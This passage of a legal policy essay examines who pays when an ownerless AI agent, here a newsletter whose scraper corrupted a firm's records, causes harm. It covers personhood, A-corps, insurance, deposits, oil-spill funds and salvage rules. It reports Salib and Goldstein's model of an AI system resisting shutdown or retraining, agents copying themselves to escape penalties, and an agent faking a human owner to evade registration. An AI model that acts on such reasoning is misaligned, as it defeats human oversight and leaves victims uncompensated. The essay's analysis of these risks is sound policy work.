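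Their objection is stronger against private owners than against guardians. When a child's guardian dies, a court can appoint another, and a public office can hold the role indefinitely. A public guardian could receive the firm's court papers and test its evidence against the newsletter. The guardian would cost money and would need the hosting company's help to control the software, but it would give the newsletter a representative in court, which a default status alone would not.

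Leibo and colleagues allow that an ownerless agent may be useful. They imagine an AI system that people trust to settle one type of dispute and that keeps running after its owner dies. Shutting it down at once would harm its users, but leaving it alone would be risky because the system or the world around it might change. A legal status would let the authorities apply milder sanctions first, such as restricting its access to communication networks.

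Registration would make these sanctions possible. A registrar would check the identity of any operator and record details of the software. It might also require a deposit, which the agent would lose if it broke the rules. A few identifiable companies supply the large AI models that agents depend on, and those companies could refuse to serve an agent that had no valid certificate or was under sanction. Other businesses would refuse too. Leibo and colleagues compare this with medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a wrongdoer. They also suggest that the system could encourage others to seize a sanctioned agent's assets. That seems reckless, because it is so hard to tell who owns a particular wallet.

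The registered title that a court would seize under their scheme is a poor substitute for a ship because the court could not sell it. They suggest making digital identities non-transferable, so that a sanctioned agent could not buy a clean one. A court could put the newsletter out of business by taking its title, much as it can take away a dangerous driver's licence, but the firm would be paid only from the wallet and any deposit. The newsletter has no title anyway, so registration would have to work by excluding unregistered agents from hosting, payments and AI models before they did any harm.

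### Whether losing money deters an agent

Personality might still be worthwhile if it made agents more careful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why an agent would need property before the law could threaten it, and Arbel and colleagues explain how the threat would work. Their combined argument has three premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals.
2. Pursuing goals takes resources, such as money and computing power.
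3. An agent that can lose resources will avoid conduct that costs it resources.

If all three are true, the law can influence agents by letting them hold property and taking it away when they do harm.

Salib and Goldstein begin with an AI system at least as capable as a human being, whose goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. The company has good reason to replace the system with one that suits it better. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once someone has shut it down or changed them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The numbers show how well each side does:

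| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000; AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000; AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0; AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000; AI 3,000 |

The humans and the AI system are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

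Threatening the system with a fine would not help, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. They favour rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, because both sides can gain from trade. In an invented example, if long-term trade were worth an extra 3,000 to each side, mutual peace would be worth 6,000 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking, so trade would make peace possible but not guarantee it.

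The result depends on the payoffs, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and a newsletter is not competing with humanity for control of the world's resources. But their point about threats applies to small agents too. A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent expects to be better off by behaving well. A simple formula for the expected cost of causing harm is:

p × (1 − s) × V

Here V is what the agent has to lose, p is the chance that a court will take it if the agent causes harm, and s is the chance that the agent would have lost it anyway. For example, an agent might have $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing it in court if it causes harm. If the money is otherwise safe, causing harm costs the agent $5,000 on average. If there is a 90% chance that somebody will shut the agent down and take the money anyway, the average cost is only $500. An agent that could gain $2,000 by causing harm would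 hold back in the first case but not in the second.

Deterrence therefore conflicts with other ways of dealing with ownerless agents. Fagan would let the first party to take custody of an abandoned agent keep it, and a cautious hosting company might switch off any ownerless agent it found. Both responses would reduce the number of agents that nobody controls, but they would also give those agents less reason to behave well in the meantime. A legislature that relied on deterrence would have to protect an ownerless agent's savings as long as the agent obeyed the law. That would be a large concession if it made the agent only slightly more careful.

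Arbel and colleagues use a comparison to Walmart to defend the idea that AI agents can respond to penalties. If an employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, it would be perverse for the law to hold only the company liable. Walmart cannot watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which do not have to feel fear to respond to a penalty. If an agent changes its approach when a tool becomes slow or expensive, it should also do so when harmful conduct leads to a penalty. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models react to different legal penalties.

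That is plausible for an agent that has information about the penalty and can weigh it against other costs. The newsletter's scraper downloads web pages at whatever speed its settings allow. A judgment would not slow it down unless information about the judgment reached the language model that runs the business and the model could change the settings.

The claim that goals take resources is harder to dispute, since an agent cannot run without computing power. But a court can use that need as leverage only while the agent still has something to do. An agent started to place a single trade may need ten minutes of computing, which a court cannot take back a year later. Arbel and colleagues would make a longer-lasting organisation liable for what its short-lived helpers do. The AI systems managing the organisation would need its money for their own plans, so they would have reason to supervise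 the helpers.

The third premise fails if the agent does not mind the loss. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent uses up resources when it copies itself to escape a penalty, because the copy needs its own money and computing power, and the original can no longer use what it gives away. This is a good answer if the agent wants to achieve its goal itself, but an agent that only wants the goal achieved, whether by itself or by something else, loses nothing by giving its money to a copy.

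Some agents would be indifferent for the simpler reason that they would have no use for savings after achieving their aim. For example, a deployer might give an agent $3,000 and the sole aim of ruining a competitor. The threat of losing its savings would not deter that agent. Even an agent that wanted to keep its money would take too little care if it had much less than the harm it could cause, as Shavell's model predicts.

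Arbel and colleagues add that deterrence could work through selection, even if no agent understood the law. Organisations whose AI managers kept incurring damages would run out of money, and the more careful ones would survive. But each failed organisation might leave victims unpaid, and careless deployers could keep setting up new ones.

### A company that AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it has a unique number in a public register.

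Digital keys determine what counts as the company's act. The owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can issue more limited permissions to other AI systems. If the newsletter were an A-corp, its manager might let one program charge subscribers and another spend up to $25 a month on email and other tools. A supplier could check each permission against the public register before accepting an order. Anything an AI system did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act, and the company could not avoid liability by arguing that the program had disobeyed instructions. The keys would also leave a record of who had authorised what.

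The A-corp is meant to solve the problem of telling one agent from another. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of the same model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy manages the A-corp. It would be foolish for that copy to give the Copenhagen copy full access to the company's money, but it might let the Copenhagen copy compare prices for cars to the airport. If every manager were equally careful, control of each company would stay with AI systems that shared its goals. A court could then penalise the company without working out how many agents were inside it.

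Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the human owners' liability to the value of their stake, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still make owners pay more if they had underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Limited liability alone would not persuade everyone to register, because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with and accident victims never get to choose. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect that the law will eventually have to require agents to act through A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials.

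The A-corp does not cover ownerless agents, because every A-corp must have an identifiable human owner. The newsletter has nobody to form one for it. If the deployer had put the newsletter into an A-corp while alive, the company would still exist, its shares would have passed to the heirs, and the register would show which wallet credentials belonged to it. The firm could then sue the company without finding anyone who had been careless in the past six years, at least if the law treated the scraper's conduct as the company's, but it would still collect only $3,000.

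The human owner also weakens the deterrent, because, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, an owner could withdraw all the company's money and close it however well its AI managers had behaved. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead reward good managers by letting them use some of the money for their own goals. That would give the managers something to lose, but the owner could end the arrangement at any time.

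### Companies with no members

Company law may already allow a company with no human owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has shown how someone might create one using a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns. The software then controls a legal person, the LLC, without being one itself.

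An LLC suits this purpose better than an ordinary corporation, whose directors must be human beings under Delaware law. But the LLC may not survive without members, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had none for a certain period, often 90 days. The plan therefore depends on whether an operating agreement can override that rule. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone some way towards accepting software as a manager. Arbel and colleagues cite the two states' statutes recognising DAOs as legal entities.

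A memberless company would solve some of the firm's problems. If the deployer had used one for the newsletter, the company would own the wallet and the heirs would have no claim to it. An LLC also needs a registered agent, a person or business that accepts its court papers, so the firm would know where to deliver them. But the registered agent does not have to defend the case or pay the damages. The public record also might not show who set up the company, since Delaware and Wyoming do not require an LLC's founding document to name its members.

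Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that the law should ban companies run by algorithms, since they would be useful mostly for crime. The threat of prison can deter a person who runs a criminal business but not software, and a company would let the software open accounts and sign contracts under a respectable name. LoPucki also feared that these companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Because states and countries compete for company registrations, one permissive government could undermine everyone else's ban.

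Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could make access to its markets and computing power conditional on registration. They also think AI-run companies would help prevent crime by making agents easier to identify. This is a fair defence of the A-corp, which has a named owner, but it does little to defend Bayern's memberless company. That company would give the firm a defendant with an official name and address, but it would also let the next deployer legally set up an agent with no person behind it.

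### Personality as a shield

The best-known objection to AI personality is that people would use it to avoid paying for harm. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make it in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warn that someone could use an artificial person as a liability shield, arranging for the AI system to do the risky work and owe the damages. They also warn that the AI system could violate other people's rights without being accountable, because it might have no money and there might be no effective way to punish it. On this view, a right to sue an AI system could leave victims worse off if it replaced their right to sue somebody who could pay.

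The collapse of the International Tin Council in 1985 shows how separate legal personality can leave an organisation's creditors unable to claim against its members. Governments had set up the council as a separate legal person to support the price of tin. When it ran out of money, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors tried to make the member governments pay, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the debts were the council's alone. The governments later paid part of the creditors' losses in a settlement.

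A deployer can already get a similar shield by setting up an ordinary company, leaving little money in it and having it run an agent. But a company usually has directors and shareholders whom a court can question and sometimes order to pay. If the newsletter were a legal person with no owner, there would be nobody behind it to pursue, and even a deployer who was still alive could tell the firm to collect from the newsletter.

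Legislators could reduce this danger by making the agent's liability additional to everyone else's. An employee who injures someone at work can be liable along with the employer, and Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to be liable either alongside their principals or in their place. Leibo and colleagues would still pursue an operator who could be found. Adding a search requirement like the one for domain names would protect most victims from losing a solvent defendant, although courts and victims might give up the search sooner if the agent's $3,000 were available.

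Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that engineers should control them directly instead of influencing them through incentives and penalties, as the law does with human agents. If they are right, there is no need to give AI agents legal personality in order to deter them.

Much of this control would come from application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs send requests to each other. A travel company's API can let an agent book a hotel room but refuse a payment above the customer's limit. Unlike a fine, this limit works whatever the agent's goals are. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to respect the duties a human agent owes a principal, including loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and have them explain their actions so that users can correct mistakes.

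This would probably prevent more harm than threatening agents with damages. If the firm's website had limited how many requests it accepted from one source, the newsletter's scraper might never have corrupted the firm's records. But a scraper can read pages meant for human visitors without going through an API, and small firms may not have good defences. Explanations are also of little use when the deployer is dead. Desai and Riedl's proposals are a better way to build and manage agents than legal personality, but they would not compensate the firm for the damage.

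Sarch and Abbott reach a similar practical conclusion about criminal law, although they take the case for punishing AI more seriously. They think that convicting an AI system could deter some crimes and express public condemnation, and that its lack of a human mind is not a decisive objection, since the law already convicts companies. They still reject the idea, partly because of the risk of "rights creep", in which treating AI systems as persons for one purpose leads to their gaining other rights, and partly because punishment could harm innocent people connected with the system. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

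### American courts and state bans

Supporters of AI personality often point to autonomy, intelligence or awareness as reasons for granting it. American judges have rarely relied on these qualities when deciding whether an artificial entity is a legal person. A search of federal and state case law from 1809 onwards, which left out disputes about human beings such as abortion cases, turned up 53 relevant decisions. Ten came from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. Sorting the judges' reasons produced 32 different considerations, of which these were among the most and least common:

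| Consideration | Share of the 53 decisions |
|---|---|
| A statute made the entity a person | 47% |
| The entity could sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute implied that it was a person | 15% |
| The entity resembled a human being | 6% |
| The entity had or lacked autonomy | 2% |

The figure for autonomy is based on a single case. Some judges also asked whether the entity consisted of individual people, which is true of a company or association but not of an AI agent. The decisions therefore give a court little basis for deciding on its own initiative that the newsletter is a person.

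The decisions are a weaker guide to what legislators should do. None of them established a general test, and some of the reasoning was circular. The ability to sue and be sued follows from being a legal person, so it cannot explain why an entity should become one. The prominence of statutes suggests that personality is mostly a matter of legislative choice, and a legislature could make that choice for AI agents as it did for companies.

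Some US states have instead ruled out legal personality for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022 and Utah in 2024, while North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so none of the three states could easily make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui. The laws would block a default status like the one Leibo and colleagues propose, but not a claim against an agent's wallet as property. It is less clear whether they would block an A-corp, since the legal person is then a company with human owners. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed this possibility by also proposing to ban AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

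## Finding a payer without seizing the agent

The firm that the newsletter harmed needs $40,000, and neither arresting the agent nor making it a legal person would raise more money than the agent has. The law could instead make another business pay, collect money before any harm occurs, or stop agents from losing their owners in the first place. Old rules about lost and ownerless things could also help, because they give someone a reason to take charge of an abandoned agent.

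| Approach | Who pays the victim? | Does it work after the deployer has gone? | Who has a reason to take care? | How could someone get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute defendant | A business that made, imported or sold the agent | Only if there is such a business | The business | By giving the software away |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Until the policy ends | The deployer, if safer agents pay less | By using services that do not check for cover |
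| Deposit | The deployer, in advance | Yes, up to the amount deposited | A deployer who hopes to get it back | By starting again under a new name |
| Industry fund | Every business that pays the levy | Yes | Hardly anyone | By inventing claims |
| Expiring credentials | Nobody | Yes, by stopping the agent | Whoever must renew them | By supplying a false owner |
| Escheat, capture and salvage | Whoever takes over the agent, if the law requires it | Yes | The person who takes over | By hiding the agent |

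### A business in the deployer's place

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that businesses place on the market or first use after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a note on the Directive's publication, reports that one of the Directive's recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

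The Directive lets victims sue the manufacturer and the maker of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses within the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable, and the same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

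If a shop in Lyon sold ready-made newsletter agents from a supplier that used a false name, it would have to pay for damage it had no part in causing unless it could identify somebody else. That gives shops a good reason to check their suppliers. Legislators could apply the same rule to hosting companies, which would then have to identify their customers or pay. The rule would work against a hidden deployer, but the newsletter's host could avoid paying by giving the firm the name of somebody who died six years ago.

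The firm could not use the Directive anyway. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. The firm's order records are business data, and the Directive does not cover purely financial loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

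Suppose instead that the scraper had destroyed a private person's family photographs. The deployer, who developed the newsletter's software for their own business, would count as its manufacturer but is dead. The volunteers who wrote the code are exempt because the Directive does not cover free software developed outside a commercial activity. The company that supplied the AI model would be liable only if the model was defective, and here the fault was in the scraper's settings. The newsletter also had no importer or seller who could be liable.

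One provision covers almost exactly this victim's situation. It applies when none of the listed businesses can be held liable, or when those that are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. Governments may then compensate the victim through a national scheme, preferably without public money, but they are not required to.

Victims also lose their rights under the Directive ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer, and the ten years start again. According to one of the Directive's recitals, they also start again when an AI system substantially changes through continuous learning. But an ownerless agent that changes little could still be running after the right to sue over it has expired.

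Businesses that are still operating have good incentives because they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the victim. They can also be liable for failing to supply safety updates while a product is under their control, so a company that can still update an abandoned agent has good reason to fix it or switch it off.

The European Commission had also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault, but it withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new legislation, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. The withdrawn rules could have helped a business that had someone to sue, but they would not have provided a defendant for the newsletter's victim.

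In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) considers who should pay when nobody can trace a machine's conduct to a human mistake. In one example, a driverless car is designed to avoid hitting people above all else. When a Mrs Arnold darts into the road, the car could swerve into a brick wall or brake hard, but it brakes gently and injures her. She would have to go through a long and expensive case to prove that a better design was possible, and a jury might think the car chose sensibly.

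Existing law works better when failures form a pattern. Engineers could not establish why some Toyotas suddenly accelerated, but Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints, and it settled one class action for $1.3 billion. Vladeck worries more about the rare accident that nobody can explain. He would make all the companies that helped to build the car jointly liable without proof of fault, an arrangement he calls "court-compelled insurance". The victim is blameless, the companies can spread the cost through their prices, and nobody has to pay for expensive experts.

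These are good reasons to make a car's manufacturers pay, but Vladeck's machines lack a principal in a different sense than the newsletter does. Nobody directed the car's decision, but the companies that built it are easy to find. The newsletter's model supplier and hosting company never worked together to produce it, and the model supplier earned at most $6,480 from it over six years, at $90 a month. If a court made the supplier pay $40,000, it might refuse to serve small customers whose agents it could not check.

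Vladeck also suggests letting the victim sue the car. He argues that a claim in rem should be possible because a robot is an object, and that an American court's remark that "robots cannot be sued" rules out only claims in personam. He would also make the car a legal person with its own insurance policy. The manufacturer, suppliers and buyer might contribute to the premium, and a switch could disable the car if the policy lapsed. With this insurance, the victim's claim would be worth much more than the car.

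### Insurance and deposits

An ownerless agent could keep its insurance for years, because automatic payments can renew a policy just as they renew a server contract. The insurer would also have a reason to care how the agent behaved. If it ignores its own costs and profit, the premium that covers its expected payments is:

premium = p × L

Here p is the chance of a loss in a year and L is its size. Suppose the chance of the $40,000 loss is 5% a year with the newsletter's scraper at full speed and 1% if it slows down. The premium would be $2,000 at full speed and $400 at the lower speed, so slowing down would save $1,600 in premiums and cost $500 in lost work. The threat of losing a $3,000 wallet was too small to justify slowing down, which is the usual difficulty with judgment-proof defendants, but an insurer that must pay the whole loss can base the premium on all $40,000.

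The newsletter makes only $240 a year, so even the cheaper policy would put it out of business unless it raised its prices. With the slower scraper and the $400 premium, each of its 40 subscribers would have to pay about $1.40 more a month. If they refused, the newsletter would close, and that might be the right result if they won't pay for the harm it is likely to do.

This depends on the insurer knowing how fast the scraper runs. It would have to inspect the software or its logs, which might cost more than the premium for such a small business. After the deployer dies, the insurer could also refuse to pay because nobody told it about the death or about later changes to the software. A compulsory scheme would therefore have to limit the reasons an insurer can give for refusing to pay a victim.

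*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) compares three ways of paying for harm by autonomous agents. A human sponsor could be fully liable, every agent could carry insurance, or each agent could deposit cryptocurrency that it would lose if it did damage. Deposits require no insurer, and an agent with a poor reputation would have to deposit more. Xu recommends relying on sponsors at first and gradually moving to insurance and deposits. Xu objects that fully liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to avoid paying, although this would benefit potential victims.

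A deposit is still available after the deployer dies, but a large one is expensive. The newsletter's deployer would have had to lock up $40,000 to cover the firm's loss in full. If that money could have earned 5% elsewhere, the deposit would cost $2,000 a year, five times as much as the $400 insurance policy. Insurance is cheaper because one insurer's reserves can cover many agents that are unlikely to all cause losses in the same year. A $3,000 deposit would be affordable but would only double what the firm could collect.

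Somebody must also decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit, because a program on a blockchain can hold the money but cannot determine by itself whether a scraper corrupted a firm's records. If poor behaviour increases the required deposit, a deployer will be tempted to abandon the agent's identity and register a new one.

### Oil spills and the barge with no owner

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds are intergovernmental bodies that pay victims of oil spills from tankers when the shipowner and the insurer do not pay enough. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (IOPC Funds, 2025) reproduces the treaties behind this system.

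The shipowner is liable first, without proof of carelessness, except for a few causes such as war or an extraordinary natural disaster. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the insurance is ended early, it stays valid for three months after the authorities receive notice. Every such tanker must also carry a certificate of insurance. According to IOPC Funds (2025), this applies even to ships registered outside the treaty countries when they use a member country's ports, so an owner cannot avoid the requirement by registering a tanker elsewhere.

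The treaty normally caps what the owner pays, according to the ship's size. For a ship of more than 5,000 units of tonnage, the cap is:

cap = 4.51 million + 631 × (T − 5,000), up to 89.77 million

T is the tonnage, and the amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines. The owner of a tanker with a tonnage of 50,000 could limit its liability to about SDR 32.9 million. The main fund brings the total available for one spill to SDR 203 million, and a supplementary fund, which countries can choose to join, raises it to SDR 750 million.

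Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for the funds. The main fund collects from those that receive more than 150,000 tonnes a year. These companies are easy to find because they need ports, storage tanks and refineries. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion in compensation.

In February 2024, the unmanned barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of oil. According to Homan's *Gulfstream, Trinidad & Tobago*, the tug towing it, the *Solo Creed*, switched off its tracking system and fled without raising the alarm. The barge apparently had no insurance. By March 2026, the authorities still had not identified its owner (IOPC Funds, 2026).

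The tug turned up in Angola in May 2024. A court in Luanda granted an order for its arrest and guards went on board, but the tug escaped within months and had still not been found by March 2026. Salvors recovered 32,675 barrels of oil from the barge, and the authorities auctioned the oil. Only one buyer was willing to bid for oil of unknown origin, and it paid about $986,000. The barge was sent for scrap.

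The oil was worth only about 2% of the $48.5 million claimed. The main fund still paid, even though it had no owner or insurer to share the cost. By March 2026 its experts had assessed 306 of the 357 claims, and it had paid about 18% of the amount claimed. Many claimants were in the fishing industry.

This is the best evidence that a fund can pay for harm caused by something with no identifiable owner, but the payment was not quick. Kopec Nicolas notes that the government of Trinidad and Tobago at first had to finance the response alone, because it was unclear until May 2024 whether the fund would be liable. The country had joined the treaties but had not put them into its domestic law.

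For AI agents, a levy could fall on the companies that sell access to AI models and rent out servers. A charge of $1 a year on each of two million agents would cover 50 losses the size of the firm's. Vladeck mentions an American precedent outside shipping, a vaccine tax that funds compensation for children injured by certain vaccines. Some agents would avoid the levy, for instance by running a public model on a private computer. Their victims could still claim, just as the fishermen in Tobago could claim over a barge whose owner had bought no insurance.

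In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose an industry fund for harm from many interacting systems, when nobody can work out which system was responsible. The newsletter is a simpler case, because the firm may be able to prove which program damaged its records and lacks only a person to sue. If their fund is justified, one that covers the newsletter should be at least as easy to justify, because the evidence is better.

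The main weakness of a fund is that careful companies pay for careless ones. An oil company's contribution depends on how much oil it receives, not on the safety of the ships that deliver it. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes an agreement between shipowners and oil companies to restore the balance if either side has borne more than 60% of the cost of claims. This makes the split between the two industries fairer, but it does not reward an individual company for being careful.

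A fund for AI agents could improve on this by charging more for agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, and less for agents with limits on what they can do. After paying the firm, the fund could also take over its claim and sue the deployer for the $40,000 if the deployer turned out to be alive. Deployers would then have less to gain from disappearing.

Fraud would be a harder problem than it is with oil, which leaves visible damage and can be tested in a laboratory. A firm that corrupted its own records could blame an ownerless agent that nobody can find. The fund would have to ask for evidence such as website logs, and might make claimants bear the first part of each loss.

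### Keeping an owner attached

If the newsletter had stopped soon after its deployer died, the firm would have lost nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an architecture meant to keep a responsible person behind every agent. It registers each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Digital documents attached to the system define what it may do, and software checks each act against them as it happens. Like the A-corp, the architecture depends on having a person behind the agent.

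The paper argues that this could make liability workable, because if governments made deployers strictly liable without such records, deployers could not manage or insure the risk. It also argues that a responsible director could not let a company use agents without some way to limit and revoke their authority, because published incidents have already made the danger foreseeable. If courts agreed, a deployer who launched an agent without a way to revoke its authority would find it hard to deny carelessness.

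Expiring credentials would make revocation automatic. Suppose the newsletter needed a credential to buy hosting and receive payments, and a person had to renew it every year. If the deployer was equally likely to die at any point in the year, the newsletter would run for another six months on average, and twelve at most. With monthly renewal, the average would be about two weeks. Shorter periods leave less time for harm, but they also make a useful agent more likely to stop because its owner is ill or has forgotten a deadline. A warning followed by a gradual loss of services would reduce this risk.

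The newsletter could not renew its own credential if the system required a human being. But services outside the system might deal with it anyway, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework among its limits. Refusing service works best when a few large companies provide something the agent needs. Ports can turn away an uninsured tanker because it has nowhere else to unload, but an agent can look for a host in another country.

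An agent might also pretend to have an owner. Hu and Fangting explore this in ERC-42424, their fictional inheritance standard. It requires each agent to have a human owner and an heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, registered human members of the community vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

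Hu and Fangting tested the design by imagining attacks on it and repairs to it, with language models helping to play both sides. In one attack, criminals bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent. In another, they hide a real death so that the agent keeps earning for whoever has its keys. The standard might also give somebody a motive to kill an owner. The repairs require more witnesses, delay transfers and allow the person declared dead to object.

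In the last attack, an agent fabricates a human owner from bought credentials and hired stand-ins, and names one of its own wallets as the heir. The records are in perfect order, but no real person is responsible. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between checks and evasion never ends, because each stricter check makes a convincing false identity more valuable.

This thought experiment does not show how often such fraud would succeed. Requiring the registered owner to appear in person before an official once a year would make the fraud expensive, and an agent earning $240 a year could not afford to hire many stand-ins. The greater danger may be a living deployer who pays a poor acquaintance to be the registered owner. The firm would then have a real person to sue, but that person could not pay $40,000. Registration therefore works better alongside compulsory insurance than in place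 of it.

Heirs may also refuse to inherit the agent. Nobody who knew about the firm's loss would accept a newsletter that earned $240 a year if the $40,000 claim came with it. The law could let heirs take an agent without its past debts, or let them shut it down. Hu and Fangting choose inheritance partly because they are writing about infrastructure that can't be switched off. The newsletter runs on an ordinary server, so the simplest rule would be to shut it down unless somebody agrees to be responsible for it.

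*Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026), a technical proposal from July 2026, takes the opposite approach. It describes how an agent with no human or organisation behind it could register itself. The agent would pay an entry fee and receive a permanent record of its identity. Other parties would pay to consult that record, and the agent would receive a share of those fees. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires on 8 January 2027 unless somebody renews or replaces it.

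Morrison includes safeguards against agents that try to make money by paying themselves. The operator of the register can also end an agent's right to earn from its record. But the entry fee does not go into a reserve for victims, and nobody has to insure the agent. The register identifies an ownerless agent by an empty field for the principal's name in its credential, but a hidden deployer could leave that field empty too.

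The proposal could still be a useful starting point. Victims would have a record to point to, and a register that can charge an entry fee could also require a deposit or proof of insurance. Without that requirement, the proposal would help ownerless agents but not the people they harm.

### Rules for things nobody owns

Under the long-standing rule of escheat, property without an owner goes to the state. When an English company dissolves, for instance, whatever it still owns passes to the Crown. If the newsletter had belonged to such a company, the Crown could have taken the $3,000 and told the host to switch off the server. But the Crown can disclaim property it does not want, and it would have little reason to keep a newsletter that had just caused a $40,000 loss.

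Escheat would suit ownerless agents better if a public office had to secure them and pay their victims before the state kept anything. Even then, the firm would receive no more than $3,000. The deployer's heirs may also own the newsletter without knowing it, so the office would first have to look for them.

Hu and Fangting, who call ownerless agents feral, look to animal law. It treats domesticated animals as property and generally makes a wild animal the property of whoever captures it. Feral animals fall in between, and governments decide what to do with each kind. The United States protects mustangs as part of its heritage but treats feral pigs as pests.

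Hu and Fangting expect that people would compete to take over ownerless AI agents if capture applied to them. Like Fagan's proposal for abandoned agents in the cloud, this would supply new owners at no public expense. But people would mostly look for agents that hold a lot of money. Nobody would want a program that had $500 in its wallet and damaged a different website every day, particularly if its new owner became liable for future harm. Capture would also tempt thieves to break into agents whose owners were only away temporarily. Taking over the newsletter should therefore require public notice and a waiting period.

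Salvage is more promising because it rewards people for removing a danger. A salvor who voluntarily rescues a ship or its cargo at sea can claim a reward from the owners of what was saved. The traditional rule is "no cure, no pay", and the reward cannot exceed the value of the rescued property.

That limit can make a worthwhile rescue unprofitable. Suppose the program with $500 causes $1,000 of damage a day, and a security company could spend $2,000 working with the program's host to stop it. Even a reward of the full $500 would leave the company $1,500 worse off, so it would do nothing, although another week of damage would cost other people $7,000.

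Maritime law had the same problem with ships that threatened to pollute the coast but were hardly worth saving. The International Convention on Salvage (1989) allows a salvor who works on such a ship to recover its expenses from the shipowner even if the ship is lost. If the salvor prevents or reduces environmental damage, it can receive up to 30% more, or up to 100% more in exceptional cases. With the 30% increase, the security company would receive $2,600 and make a profit of $600. An ownerless agent has no owner to pay this, so the money would have to come from an industry fund. The fund could save a good deal in compensation by paying for early rescues.

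Rescuers need legal protection too. Under the oil pollution treaty, victims cannot sue salvors who act with the owner's consent or on a public authority's instructions, unless the salvors cause the damage deliberately or recklessly. A security company that stopped an ownerless agent would have no owner to ask for consent, so it should first get permission from a court or public office. Getting permission first would also make it harder for someone to break into a stranger's agent and claim to be rescuing it.

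The fund would also have to watch for people who create the danger themselves. If it paid $2,600 for stopping a harmful agent, a dishonest programmer could release one under a false name and then offer to stop it. The fund could refuse to reward anyone connected with the agent, but to find the connection it would again have to identify a deployer who was hiding.
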